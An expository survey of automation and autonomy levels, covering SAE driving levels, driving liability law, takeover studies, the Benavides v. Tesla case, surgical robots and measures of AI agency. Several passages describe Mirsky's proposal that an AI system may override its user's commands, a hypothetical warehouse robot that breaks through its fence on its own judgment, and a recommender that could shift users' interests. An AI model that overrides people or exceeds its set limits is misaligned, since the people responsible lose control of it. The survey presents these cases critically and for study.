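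A single number cannot describe how automated a military drone is. Within the same minute, the drone may hold its altitude without help, propose a route for its operator to approve, and leave the decision to fire entirely to a person. If it loses radio contact, it may fly home by itself. The board wanted designers to specify instead which decisions belong to people and which to the computer, in each phase of a mission and for each person in the chain of command.

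Sheridan and Verplank's laboratory had itself distinguished between sharing and trading control, which the ten levels do not. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at once, such as when the person steers a robot arm while the computer limits its grip force. They trade control when one hands the task to the other. The ten levels cannot show how often control changes hands, or whether the person receives it with enough time to act.

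Airlines had a similar experience. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US Federal Aviation Administration working group, which found that several airlines had first defined levels of automation for their pilots as a simple hierarchy. Some gave this up and instead let pilots choose whatever combination of features suited the situation. Pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, and the combinations have no natural order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, the speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

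In the remaining simulator study, from 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce these judgments by measuring how often and for how long each automatic device was active, and how often people did a device's work by hand. Depending on the formula they chose, they could have assigned almost any level to a scenario. This is a stronger objection to using levels to describe a whole job than to using them to compare two versions of the same software, where the designer knows exactly what has changed.

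### The defence of levels

Few defenders of levels think a single number is enough to describe a system's automation. The four-function model scores the drone's route planning and weapons separately, and a designer can let a score change during operation, which engineers call adaptive automation. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argues that simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others can address some doubts about its value in design.

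Those doubts came from David Kaber, who had criticised levels. But according to Jamieson and Skraaning, he considers them handy, hopes that finer-grained levels will predict people's behaviour better, and would keep them until designers have a replacement.

Jamieson and Skraaning reply that engineers should not rely on a poor predictor just because nothing better exists, least of all in safety-critical work. They also think finer levels defeat the purpose, because scoring every function, device and moment separately describes one system accurately but no longer helps a designer predict what to expect from the next. In their work on highly automated nuclear plants, they needed to know whether a crew should deal with many automatic agents or a single one that represents them all, and they found nothing in the research on levels to help.

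Both sides are partly right, because they want levels for different purposes. Levels work reasonably well when a designer is deciding how to automate one function, such as choosing between a system that waits for approval and one that acts unless someone objects, but they work badly as labels for an entire aircraft.

### Mission, environment and human independence

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed another alternative in the 2000s, for unmanned vehicles. Its framework, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, scores a vehicle on three axes. Mission complexity is how difficult and varied the task is. Environmental complexity covers terrain, obstacles, weather and other conditions that make the surroundings hard to handle. Human independence is how little the vehicle depends on its operator, which engineers can estimate from how often it signals for help or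 how many vehicles one person can supervise.

A robot mowing a flat, fenced field might work all day without help, while one searching a collapsed building might request input from its operator every few minutes.

| Axis | Mowing robot | Search robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | Low | High |
| Environmental complexity | Low | High |
| Human independence | High | Low |

The mower would rank higher on a scale based only on requests for help, although it would be useless in the rubble. Neither robot ranks above the other on NIST's axes. The framework also ties each result to a context, so a mower that is independent in a field can't be assumed to be independent elsewhere.

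Of the three axes, only human independence corresponds to autonomy. The other two measure how hard a job the vehicle can do, which is closer to capability. Keeping the axes separate lets a buyer see whether a vehicle needs little supervision because it is good or because its job is easy. But the axes do not show which decisions the operator makes, so a designer would still need something like the four functions.

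### Levels for AI systems

Recent authors have adapted these ideas to AI. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) proposes six levels for AI teammates, modeled on those for self-driving cars. They range from a factory arm that repeats fixed movements to a farm manager that revises its own long-term strategy. Mirsky then considers when a system at each level should refuse an instruction, as a guide dog does when obeying would lead its owner into the path of a car.

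Refusal has no obvious place among the ten levels. At level 6 the computer chooses an action that the person can veto, but a guide dog can veto the action its handler chooses. In Mirsky's model, an AI system compares its user's likely plan with standing aims such as safety. If they conflict, it may suggest another plan, ask a question or, if necessary, override the command. For example, a guide robot could take a safe turn but propose a different route if that turn would later lead to a dangerous crossing.

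The scheme's boundaries are unclear. Mirsky puts a grammar checker that only makes suggestions at level 1, and keeps it there even when it makes corrections without permission, treating this as a mild form of disobedience. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, that change would move it from level 4 to level 7 or higher. Mirsky also imagines a warehouse robot, confined to a fenced area, that breaks out during a fire to remove explosives. The owner could not rely on the fence to contain this robot, because the robot can decide when the fence no longer applies.

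Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace their approach to the undersea scale. They combine a five-level scale of the user's role with twelve separate scores for an AI agent, including how much it can reach, whether its actions are reversible and how sensitive its data are. Each score runs from 1 to 3, and a single 3 puts the agent in the highest risk tier. Averaging the scores would hide the danger, because an agent with eleven 1s and a 3 for irreversible actions averages only 14/12, or about 1.2.

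The rule is also coarse. Long-term memory scores a 3, so a harmless note-taking assistant that remembers earlier conversations would be in the same tier as an agent that can make irreversible payments. An organisation with many such assistants might give all its agents equal attention, which a risk scale should prevent.

Neither proposal includes data on how people cope when an AI system fails. Liu and colleagues cite a controlled study by Neil Perry and colleagues, in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one but believed it was more secure. This resembles the overconfidence that worries automation researchers, though the assistant was far weaker than current ones. The study only compared programmers with and without an assistant, so it cannot show whether they do worse when an assistant acts by itself than when it only makes suggestions.

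## The levels of driving automation and the laws built on them

Carmakers and road regulators describe driving features with six levels, numbered 0 to 5, from a standard called J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued the standard in 2014. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) was still the latest edition in March 2026, although the international standards body ISO has marked its own, technically equivalent version for revision, according to iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

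The ten-level undersea scale grades systems by who makes the decisions. J3016 instead splits driving into parts and assigns each part to the person or the system. Legislators in Germany, California and Britain have had to decide separately who pays or can be punished after a crash.

### The parts of driving

The "dynamic driving task" is SAE's term for the moment-to-moment work of driving. It includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling. It excludes choosing a destination or a departure time.

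A system automates part of this task only if it does so on a sustained basis, meaning that it keeps working as things happen around the car. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so a car with no other automation is Level 0. Ordinary cruise control is also Level 0, because it holds its speed whatever the car in front does. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car in front, is Level 1.

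The operational design domain is the set of conditions a feature is designed for, such as motorways with separated lanes at speeds below 60 km/h. In J3016, the fallback begins when the system fails or is about to leave those conditions. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. This stop is called a minimal risk condition.

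### From the parts to the levels

A feature's level depends on whether it controls either steering or speed, whether it controls both at once, whether it also watches the road and responds, whether it also performs the fallback, and whether its operating conditions are limited.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
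| 1: Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional | System | System | User, when needed | Limited |
| 4: High | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 2 the driver must supervise constantly, even if the car allows hands-free driving. At Level 3 the user need not watch the road but must respond to a request to take over, after which the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. The user must also notice an obvious failure such as a burst tyre, and may therefore read but not sleep. At Level 4 the user can sleep, because the car will bring itself to a stop if nobody takes over at the end of the motorway.

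Level 5 covers any road and weather that a typical driver could reasonably manage. A Level 5 car may still pull over in a blizzard, and it is still Level 5 if the law is the only thing preventing it from crossing a border.

A driverless car's level can depend on what its remote staff do. If the car stops in front of an object and an employee looking through its cameras tells it that the object is an empty bag, the system is still driving, so it can be at Level 4. If the car sometimes needs the employee to take over the steering and brakes, it is at Level 3, even with nobody inside.

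### Roles and skill

A level describes how a feature's designers divided the driving task between the user and the system, not how well the feature drives. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE considers it impossible to devise tests that would conclusively verify it. A Level 3 user who falls asleep is still responsible for the fallback. A prototype intended for Level 4 is classified as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it.

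A higher level can be easier to build than a lower one. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind barriers. A Level 3 feature that handles open roads and bad weather needs much more capability. SAE International covers driving quality in a separate document, *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (2025).

Levels also apply to features rather than cars. One car may have adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a motorway assistant at Level 2 and automatic valet parking at Level 4, so its level depends on which feature is on.

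SAE describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they are names for categories, not ranks, and rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, find that people still treat them as ranks. This is unsurprising, because each level gives the system something that the level below leaves to the driver. The levels do rank how much of the driving a feature does, but not how well it drives.

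Even specialists have trouble applying the categories. Kim and colleagues put lane keeping assistance at Level 1, but SAE excludes it from driving automation because it intervenes only briefly. Lane centring, which steers continuously, is the Level 1 feature.

A company can keep a very capable system at Level 2 by telling drivers to supervise it, because the level depends on the maker's intention. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can handle most of a door-to door journey, but the driver must supervise it throughout. The assigned level affects who is responsible and, in some places, which law applies.

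### Germany, California and Britain

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow what it calls highly and fully automated driving, which roughly matches Level 3. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals them to, or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer be used as intended. Whoever switches the system on remains the driver in law. The car must record when control passes between the driver and the system, so that a court can find out which was in control.

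A second amendment, in 2021, allows vehicles without a driver in operating areas that the authorities have approved. These vehicles must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help, which puts them at Level 4. A person called the technical supervisor oversees the vehicle remotely and can approve a manoeuvre or shut the vehicle down, but does not have to monitor it constantly.

California's regulations use SAE's scale directly. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles requires manufacturers to get a permit before testing or deploying Level 3 to 5 vehicles on public roads. A Level 2 system does not need one, however well it drives. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, because there is no driver to ticket.

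The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers Great Britain, does not use the levels. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if a feature can drive it safely and legally without anyone monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The safety standard must be at least as high as that of a careful and competent human driver. The Act also requires each authorised vehicle to have a named company, the authorised self-driving entity, that answers for how it drives. The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

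| | Germany | California | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Statutory categories close to Levels 3 and 4 | SAE Levels 3 to 5 | Safe and legal driving that nobody has to monitor |
| Who grants permission | Vehicle approval authority, and local authorities for driverless areas | DMV | Secretary of State |
| Who has continuing duties | Keeper, manufacturer, and driver or technical supervisor | Manufacturer, and any human operator | Authorised self-driving entity, and any user in charge |

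The British test has an advantage over SAE's levels as a basis for law because it assesses how well the vehicle drives, so a manufacturer cannot pass it on design intent alone. But the regulator has to judge whether the driving is safe enough, which takes much more evidence than a design document provides.

### One crash at two levels

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h in heavy motorway traffic. The lorry in front changes lanes and reveals a stationary van 40 metres ahead. The car does not brake, and the crash injures the van's driver. The person in the car's driving seat was reading email. An attentive driver could have stopped in about 33 metres, travelling 21 metres during a 1.5-second reaction time and 12 while braking hard.

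The same car can operate at Level 2 or Level 3. Koenig's *Road to autonomous driving*, a BMW press release, announced that the 7 Series was the first car approved with a combination of a Level 2 motorway assistant and a Level 3 system.

If the Level 2 assistant was on, the driver would be at fault under German, British and Californian law for failing to watch the road, and could face a penalty. In Germany, the car's keeper is also liable, even if not at fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. In Britain, the driver's insurer pays once the victim has shown negligence, which is easy here. In California, the driver is also liable for negligence. The victim could also sue the manufacturer, but would have to show that the product was defective, for example because its warning system let drivers look away for too long.

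Now suppose the Level 3 system was on and did not ask the driver to take over.

| | Who pays the victim | Position of the person in the driving seat |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The keeper's insurer | Probably not at fault, because the law allowed them to look away |
| California | No special rule; probably the manufacturer, the driver or both | Still the "operator" under the statute, so a court would have to decide whether reading was reasonable |
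| Great Britain, if the feature is authorised | The car's insurer, without proof of negligence | Immune from prosecution for how the car drove |

The German and British insurers could try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In Britain, the regulator could also fine the authorised self-driving entity or suspend the vehicle's authorisation. If the vehicle were not authorised, British law would treat the person in the seat as an ordinary driver, even if the manufacturer called the feature Level 3. The California case assumes that the manufacturer had a permit for the feature.

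The German system changes least for the victim between the two levels, because the keeper's liability never depended on who was driving. When an automated system causes the crash, though, Germany doubles the maximum that a keeper can owe without fault, to €10 million for deaths and injuries. The British rules protect the person in the driving seat the most, and California's leave the most for courts to decide.

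The result would be different if the Level 3 system had asked the driver to take over 15 seconds earlier and the driver had kept reading. The driver would have broken the German duty to respond, and the British immunity would have ended once the transition period was over. Both laws therefore depend on how long a person needs to start driving again.

### How long people take to take over

A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of how quickly people take over from automated driving. People took about 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone, and responded faster when the situation was urgent.

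Drivers can take over quickly but do it badly. In a 2013 driving simulator study, Christian Gold and colleagues warned people either 5 or 7 seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with less time decided faster but generally drove worse.

In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton studied how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car when there is no emergency. They asked 26 people in a simulator, sometimes while they were reading, to take over at 70 mph when they felt ready. The drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds, and were usually slower if they had been reading. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, enough time for a car at 95 km/h to travel about a kilometre.

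Under the United Nations rules that European Level 3 cars follow, a car normally has to wait at least 10 seconds after requesting that the driver take over before it begins to stop by itself. Ten seconds is longer than most people in these studies needed to touch the controls, but much shorter than the drivers in Merat's study needed to recover fully. The rule is reasonable in a traffic jam, where a car that gets no response can stop in its lane at low speed. It is harder to justify at 130 km/h, the maximum speed allowed since 2023.

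Most of the studies took place in simulators, where people knew that researchers were watching and that a mistake could not hurt them. Someone who has used the system for months without being asked to take over may react more slowly. The figures also apply only to Level 3, where the car gives a warning. At Level 2, the driver may have to notice the danger unaided, and in the motorway example that left less than 3 seconds.

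### Benavides v. Tesla

A crash in Florida tested how far a Level 2 label protects the manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

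Under J3016, watching the road was McGee's job, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and that punitive damages added $200 million. McGee had already settled, and Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

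Tesla blamed the driver, who had also been pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that the company had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. The levels differ on the first point. Under J3016, Level 3 and 4 features are designed to enforce their own operating limits, but Level 1 and 2 features are not expected to. A Level 3 feature designed for motorways should not have worked at that intersection.

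In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. She also rejected Tesla's objection to the jury hearing Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. Tesla had used those claims for years to sell the feature (Electrek, 2026).

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups told the court that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief for Tesla. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million if it counted only Tesla's share of the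 compensation. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

The verdict concerns one product under Florida law, and the jury assigned most of the blame to the driver, so it does not move responsibility for Level 2 driving to manufacturers in general. It does show that a manufacturer can owe damages for failing to prevent foreseeable inattention, even when the driver plainly should have been watching. Other juries have sided with Tesla in Autopilot cases, so the outcome depends heavily on the facts of each case.

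### What a feature may be called

A driving system's name can change how drivers see their role. Kim and colleagues cite research by Harms and colleagues in which people felt less responsible for safe driving when a system's name contained "auto" or "automatic" rather than "assist". In the same research, 92 per cent of consumers thought they could already buy a self-driving car, although no Level 3 car had yet reached the European market.

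In 2020 a regional court in Munich ruled at first instance that Tesla's advertising, including the term "Autopilot", misled buyers about what the cars could do. In California, an administrative law judge reached a similar conclusion about "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and the DMV adopted the decision in December 2025. Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state by dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing there. A 2022 California law also prohibits naming or advertising a Level 2 feature in a way that suggests the car drives itself.

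The UK's 2024 Act creates offences for marketing a vehicle as self-driving without an authorisation. SAE advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it to mean too many different things. BSI (2023), Britain's standards body, kept the term in its vocabulary because the public understands it best. The British approach seems more practical, since people will go on saying "self-driving" whatever engineers recommend, and it helps to reserve the word for cars that nobody has to watch.

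Some critics would replace the six levels in public communication with three modes: assisted, automated and autonomous. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute has proposed definitions based on what the user must do. In assisted mode the driver stays responsible, in automated mode the driver must respond to requests, and in autonomous mode there is nothing to take over. This drops the distinction between Levels 1 and 2, which matters little to someone who has to watch the road in either case. Kim and colleagues held a workshop with seven experts, reviewed manuals and media reports, and concluded that it is hard to find a scheme clearly better than SAE's. Seven people are too few to settle that, but they also list several earlier attempts that solved one problem and created another.

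### Level 3 cars and driverless taxis in late 2026

Level 3 driving has become less available in Europe. BMW introduced its system in March 2024 as a €6,000 option. The system worked only at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated lanes, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW left it out of the revised 7 Series in 2026. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that the company blames weak demand but is still developing the technology.

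Mercedes-Benz has also withdrawn its system, which could reach 95 km/h. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, 2026) describes the replacement as "Level 2++", a name that J3016 does not allow. S&P Global (2026) reports that Stellantis shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025.

The commercial problem with Level 3 was that buyers paid thousands of euros to look away from the road only in certain traffic jams. The new Mercedes assistant helps for most of a journey, provided the driver keeps watching. The manufacturers give demand and cost as their reasons for the change, but it also makes the driver responsible for every mistake again.

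WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is still pursuing higher levels of automation, with work on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph and tests of a Level 4 robotaxi in Abu Dhabi. China approved two Level 3 models for limited use in December 2025.

Driverless taxis are spreading, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*. Waymo carries paying passengers with nobody in the driving seat in several American cities, and companies such as Baidu run similar services in China. These services are Level 4 because the cars work only within set areas and must be able to stop safely by themselves. Manufacturers have therefore made more progress by skipping Level 3 than by passing through it, which supports SAE's insistence that the levels are not an order of deployment. A taxi company can choose its streets, maintain its own cars and employ remote staff, whereas a carmaker that sells a Level 3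 car has to rely on whoever is in the driving seat.

### Surgical robots

Surgical robots range from remotely controlled instruments to machines that cut bone according to a plan. In 2017 Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots, also numbered 0 to 5. Audrey Lee and colleagues adapted these levels in a 2024 review of surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared between 2015 and 2023. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 such robots.

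| Level | Robots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Robot assistance | 42 | 86% |
| 2: Task autonomy | 4 | 8% |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | 3 | 6% |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0% |

The level numbers for surgical robots resemble SAE's but have different meanings. A Level 3 car drives itself until it alerts the driver to take over. A Level 3 surgical robot, in Yang's scheme, can generate a plan for a task and carry it out once the surgeon has chosen or approved it. Mirsky's Level 3 is closer to the car's, with a robot that stitches a wound alone and alerts the surgeon to unexpected bleeding. A hospital comparing robots by level would have to check which scale each manufacturer had used.

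Handing over control is also harder in surgery. A car can usually stop at the roadside, but an operation that stops halfway may leave a patient bleeding, so a surgeon has to be ready to take over throughout. The review's levels have no legal force, since the FDA clears devices mainly by risk and intended use. The counts show only what was on the market by 2023, not what robots can do in a laboratory.

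### Machines that change after they leave the factory

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers machines such as factory robots. Its assessment rules depend on whether a machine learns rather than on its level of automation. An independent body must assess any system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. For many other machines, the manufacturer can do the assessment itself.

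Two robot arms on the same production line could therefore face different rules. If one uses machine learning to detect a person's hand and stop in time, an independent body has to assess that system. This requirement does not apply to an arm that uses machine learning to pick out ripe apples, because a wrong choice only spoils the fruit. Both arms may be equally autonomous, and the apple picker may even be more sophisticated.

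The regulation also requires that a self-evolving machine stay within its defined task and range of movement, and that people be able to correct it at any time. Mirsky imagines a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence during a fire. That robot would not comply with the regulation, even if there were good reasons for breaking through.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The word clearly fits a robot that keeps learning in the factory. It fits less well if the developer trained the hand detector beforehand and no longer updates it, although most of the risk, that the detector fails to recognise a hand, is the same in both cases. A manufacturer that wants to avoid a dispute would do better to have the second kind of detector assessed as well.

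## Agency measured as separate properties

The levels of driving automation cover a single task in which the person has a known role. An AI agent may do tasks as different as booking flights and editing a company's accounts, and it may plan well yet be unable to do much without permission. Some researchers have therefore split agency, the capacity to act on the world in pursuit of a goal, into separate properties. Others have looked for a mathematical test of whether a system pursues a goal at all, the property that is hardest to judge by observation.

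### Four signs of increasing agency

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four properties that tend to increase an algorithm's agency, especially in combination. It gives the example of writing a literature review. A user with a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the text, while a more agentic program can do all of this when given only the topic.

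| Property | Meaning | Search engine | Program that needs only a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | It can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so | Low; the user directs each search | High |
| Directness of impact | Its actions affect the world with no person in between | Low | Higher; it selects and compiles the papers itself |
| Goal-directedness | It acts as if someone had built or trained it to achieve a measurable objective | Depends on how it ranks results | Depends on its training |
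| Long-term planning | Its decisions depend on one another over time, or it predicts far ahead | Low, if each search stands alone | Higher; each paper can affect what it looks for next |

Chan and colleagues avoid a yes-or-no definition of agency, so they do not say how much of each property makes a system an agent. They also separate agency from autonomy. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making, so they are autonomous without being agentic. An algorithm that only predicts what people will click can gain agency if its training leads it to shift people's interests instead of predicting them better.

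They chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. An earlier paper had claimed that what a computer system does "is in the control of the humans that design them". That is a fair description of a payroll program, but it fits less well when a system has learned its behaviour from data and works out its own steps, because such a system may surprise its developers even without bugs.

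Some critics object that calling software an agent shifts blame away from the people who built it. They call AI agency a myth that hides these people, including the often exploited workers whose labour the systems depend on. Chan and colleagues share this concern but argue that people who assume software cannot have agency will not recognise when they are giving up their own. They add that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, so treating software as an agent need not excuse whoever deploys it.

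The employment analogy shows that agency and responsibility can be separate, though a company's lawyers might still try to conflate them. Chan and colleagues cite a survey about fictional AI robots in which people tended to hold the developers morally responsible rather than the robots. This is mildly reassuring, but a survey about fiction is weak evidence of how a jury would react to a real accident.

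### Scoring a driverless taxi

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate each of their four properties on a scale from 0 to 5. The autonomy scale adapts SAE's driving levels. Generality runs from a single speciality, such as one game, to the whole range of human cognitive tasks. Goal complexity is low for switching off a light and high for setting a country's interest rate, which requires balancing many subgoals. At the top of that scale, a system can generate its own goals without limit.

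The efficacy score depends on how much a system can change and where it acts. A system with limited powers scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if its outputs affect the world only through people, and 3 if it acts physically. Each of the two steps up in power adds a point, and a system that can only observe scores 0. A score of 3 could describe a weak robot or a program with complete control of a simulated world. Only the robot could hurt someone, so the score alone omits a difference that matters for safety.

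Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a Waymo driverless taxi 4 for autonomy because it drives itself within certain limits but may ask remote staff for help. It gets 4 for efficacy because its actions are physical and hard to reverse but concern only transport. It also gets 4 for goal complexity because it balances safety, speed and comfort while planning a route and obeying traffic rules. It gets only 2 for generality because everything it can do is part of driving.

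| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo taxi | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Only three of the six pairs have a clear order. The taxi and Claude both rank above AlphaGo, and Claude ranks above ChatGPT-3.5. The taxi does not rank above either language model, because both are more general. The two language models are several generations old, and a current one with more tools would need new scores.

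The scores also overlap. If a company requires an employee to approve everything its software does, the software's autonomy falls, and its efficacy may fall too, because it acts through a person. Chan and colleagues would record that change mainly under directness of impact. They have no property equivalent to generality, because they are interested in what a system might do to people, not in how many kinds of work it can handle.

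Neither profile measures how strongly a system pursues a goal. Chan and colleagues name goal-directedness but give no way to calculate it. Goal complexity measures the difficulty of the goals a system can manage. This is closer to capability, and a very capable system might put little effort into pursuing a goal.

### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe may reduce the flow as well as any device could, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

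In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3.

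An experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. If the mouse starts heading left, it has adapted its policy to the effects of its actions, and it counts as an agent. To identify the mouse's goal, the experimenter can stop its position from affecting whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position was only a means to the cheese.

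Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same is true of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy is usually frozen and would not adapt.

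A test of what goal a recommender is pursuing has to include its training. Kenton and colleagues examine a proposal to make recommenders safer by having them maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks. If developers build that model from past users' behaviour, a change in how people respond to recommendations will change the predictions, and training will produce a different policy. The recommender could therefore still be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

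One problem with the method is that it merges a person and a robot that share a goal into one agent. Present-day language models are also hard to classify. Developers usually freeze a model before release, which suggests that only its training process is an agent. But if someone tells the model that the left button now does what the right one used to do, it may switch buttons immediately. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people usually adapt when suitably informed. The definition does not settle whether the model is adapting in the same way or following an unchanged policy that has received a new input.

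### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure of goal-directedness rather than a yes-or-no classification. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is reasonable to credit a system with goals when this helps to predict what it does. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better a system's choices can be predicted from a goal than by random guessing.

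To calculate it, a researcher first picks a possible goal and writes it as a utility function, which scores outcomes much as a reward function does. The researcher then works out a family of policies, one for each degree of success at the goal. Each policy is as random as it can be while still achieving that degree of success, so it assumes nothing about the system except its goal and its competence. The last step is to find the policy in the family that best predicts what the system does, and to subtract the accuracy of random guessing:

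MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(*π*) = max<sub>*q*</sub> E<sub>*π*</sub>[Σ (ln *q*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*))]

Here *U* is the utility function, *π* is the system's actual policy and *q* is a policy from the family. E<sub>*π*</sub> is the average over what the system does, *d* is a decision, *s* is what the system knows when it decides, and *n* is the number of options. The sum covers all the system's decisions.

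Suppose a mouse can go left or right, sees where the cheese is, and moves towards it 90 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The policies in the family choose the cheese with probability e<sup>*β*</sup>/(e<sup>*β*</sup> + e<sup>−*β*</sup>), where *β* stands for competence. The best predictor gives a probability of 0.9, with *β* = ln 3, or about 1.1. Its average log-probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.693 for random guessing. The score is the difference, 0.368 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

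| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The maximum is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and a mouse that is right nine times out of ten scores only a little over half of that. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets the maximum, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that putting a minus sign on the scores of policies that do worse than chance would distinguish this mouse from one that always reaches the cheese.

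A thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating would score the full 0.69 nats per decision on this measure, although it is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' causal definition. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would choose wrongly every time and still score 0.69. With the minus sign, its score would drop to −0.69, which would at least show the failure.

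Scores from different tasks are hard to compare because they add up over decisions. Ten separate choices at 90 per cent give about 3.7 nats, more than five times what a mouse that always chooses correctly can get from one choice. Easier goals also produce lower scores, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the system was pursuing the goal. MacDermott and colleagues measured policies that were optimal for reaching a goal area in a simulated grid with a cliff. The score was 37.8 when the area was a single square and 18.9 when it extended four squares along two edges.

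The result also depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any program that always responds in the same way gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly the output it produces, so scoring a language model on its own text would be pointless. If the researcher overlooks the outcome that a system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. Researchers also cannot calculate the score from a log of past behaviour alone, because the method requires running other policies in the same environment.

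Each test fixes a weakness in the other. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the causal test can find an agent in one diagram of the mouse and none in another, although both represent essentially the same situation. But their own score describes only the conditions in which the system was observed, while the causal test changes those conditions.

### Does agency depend on the observer?

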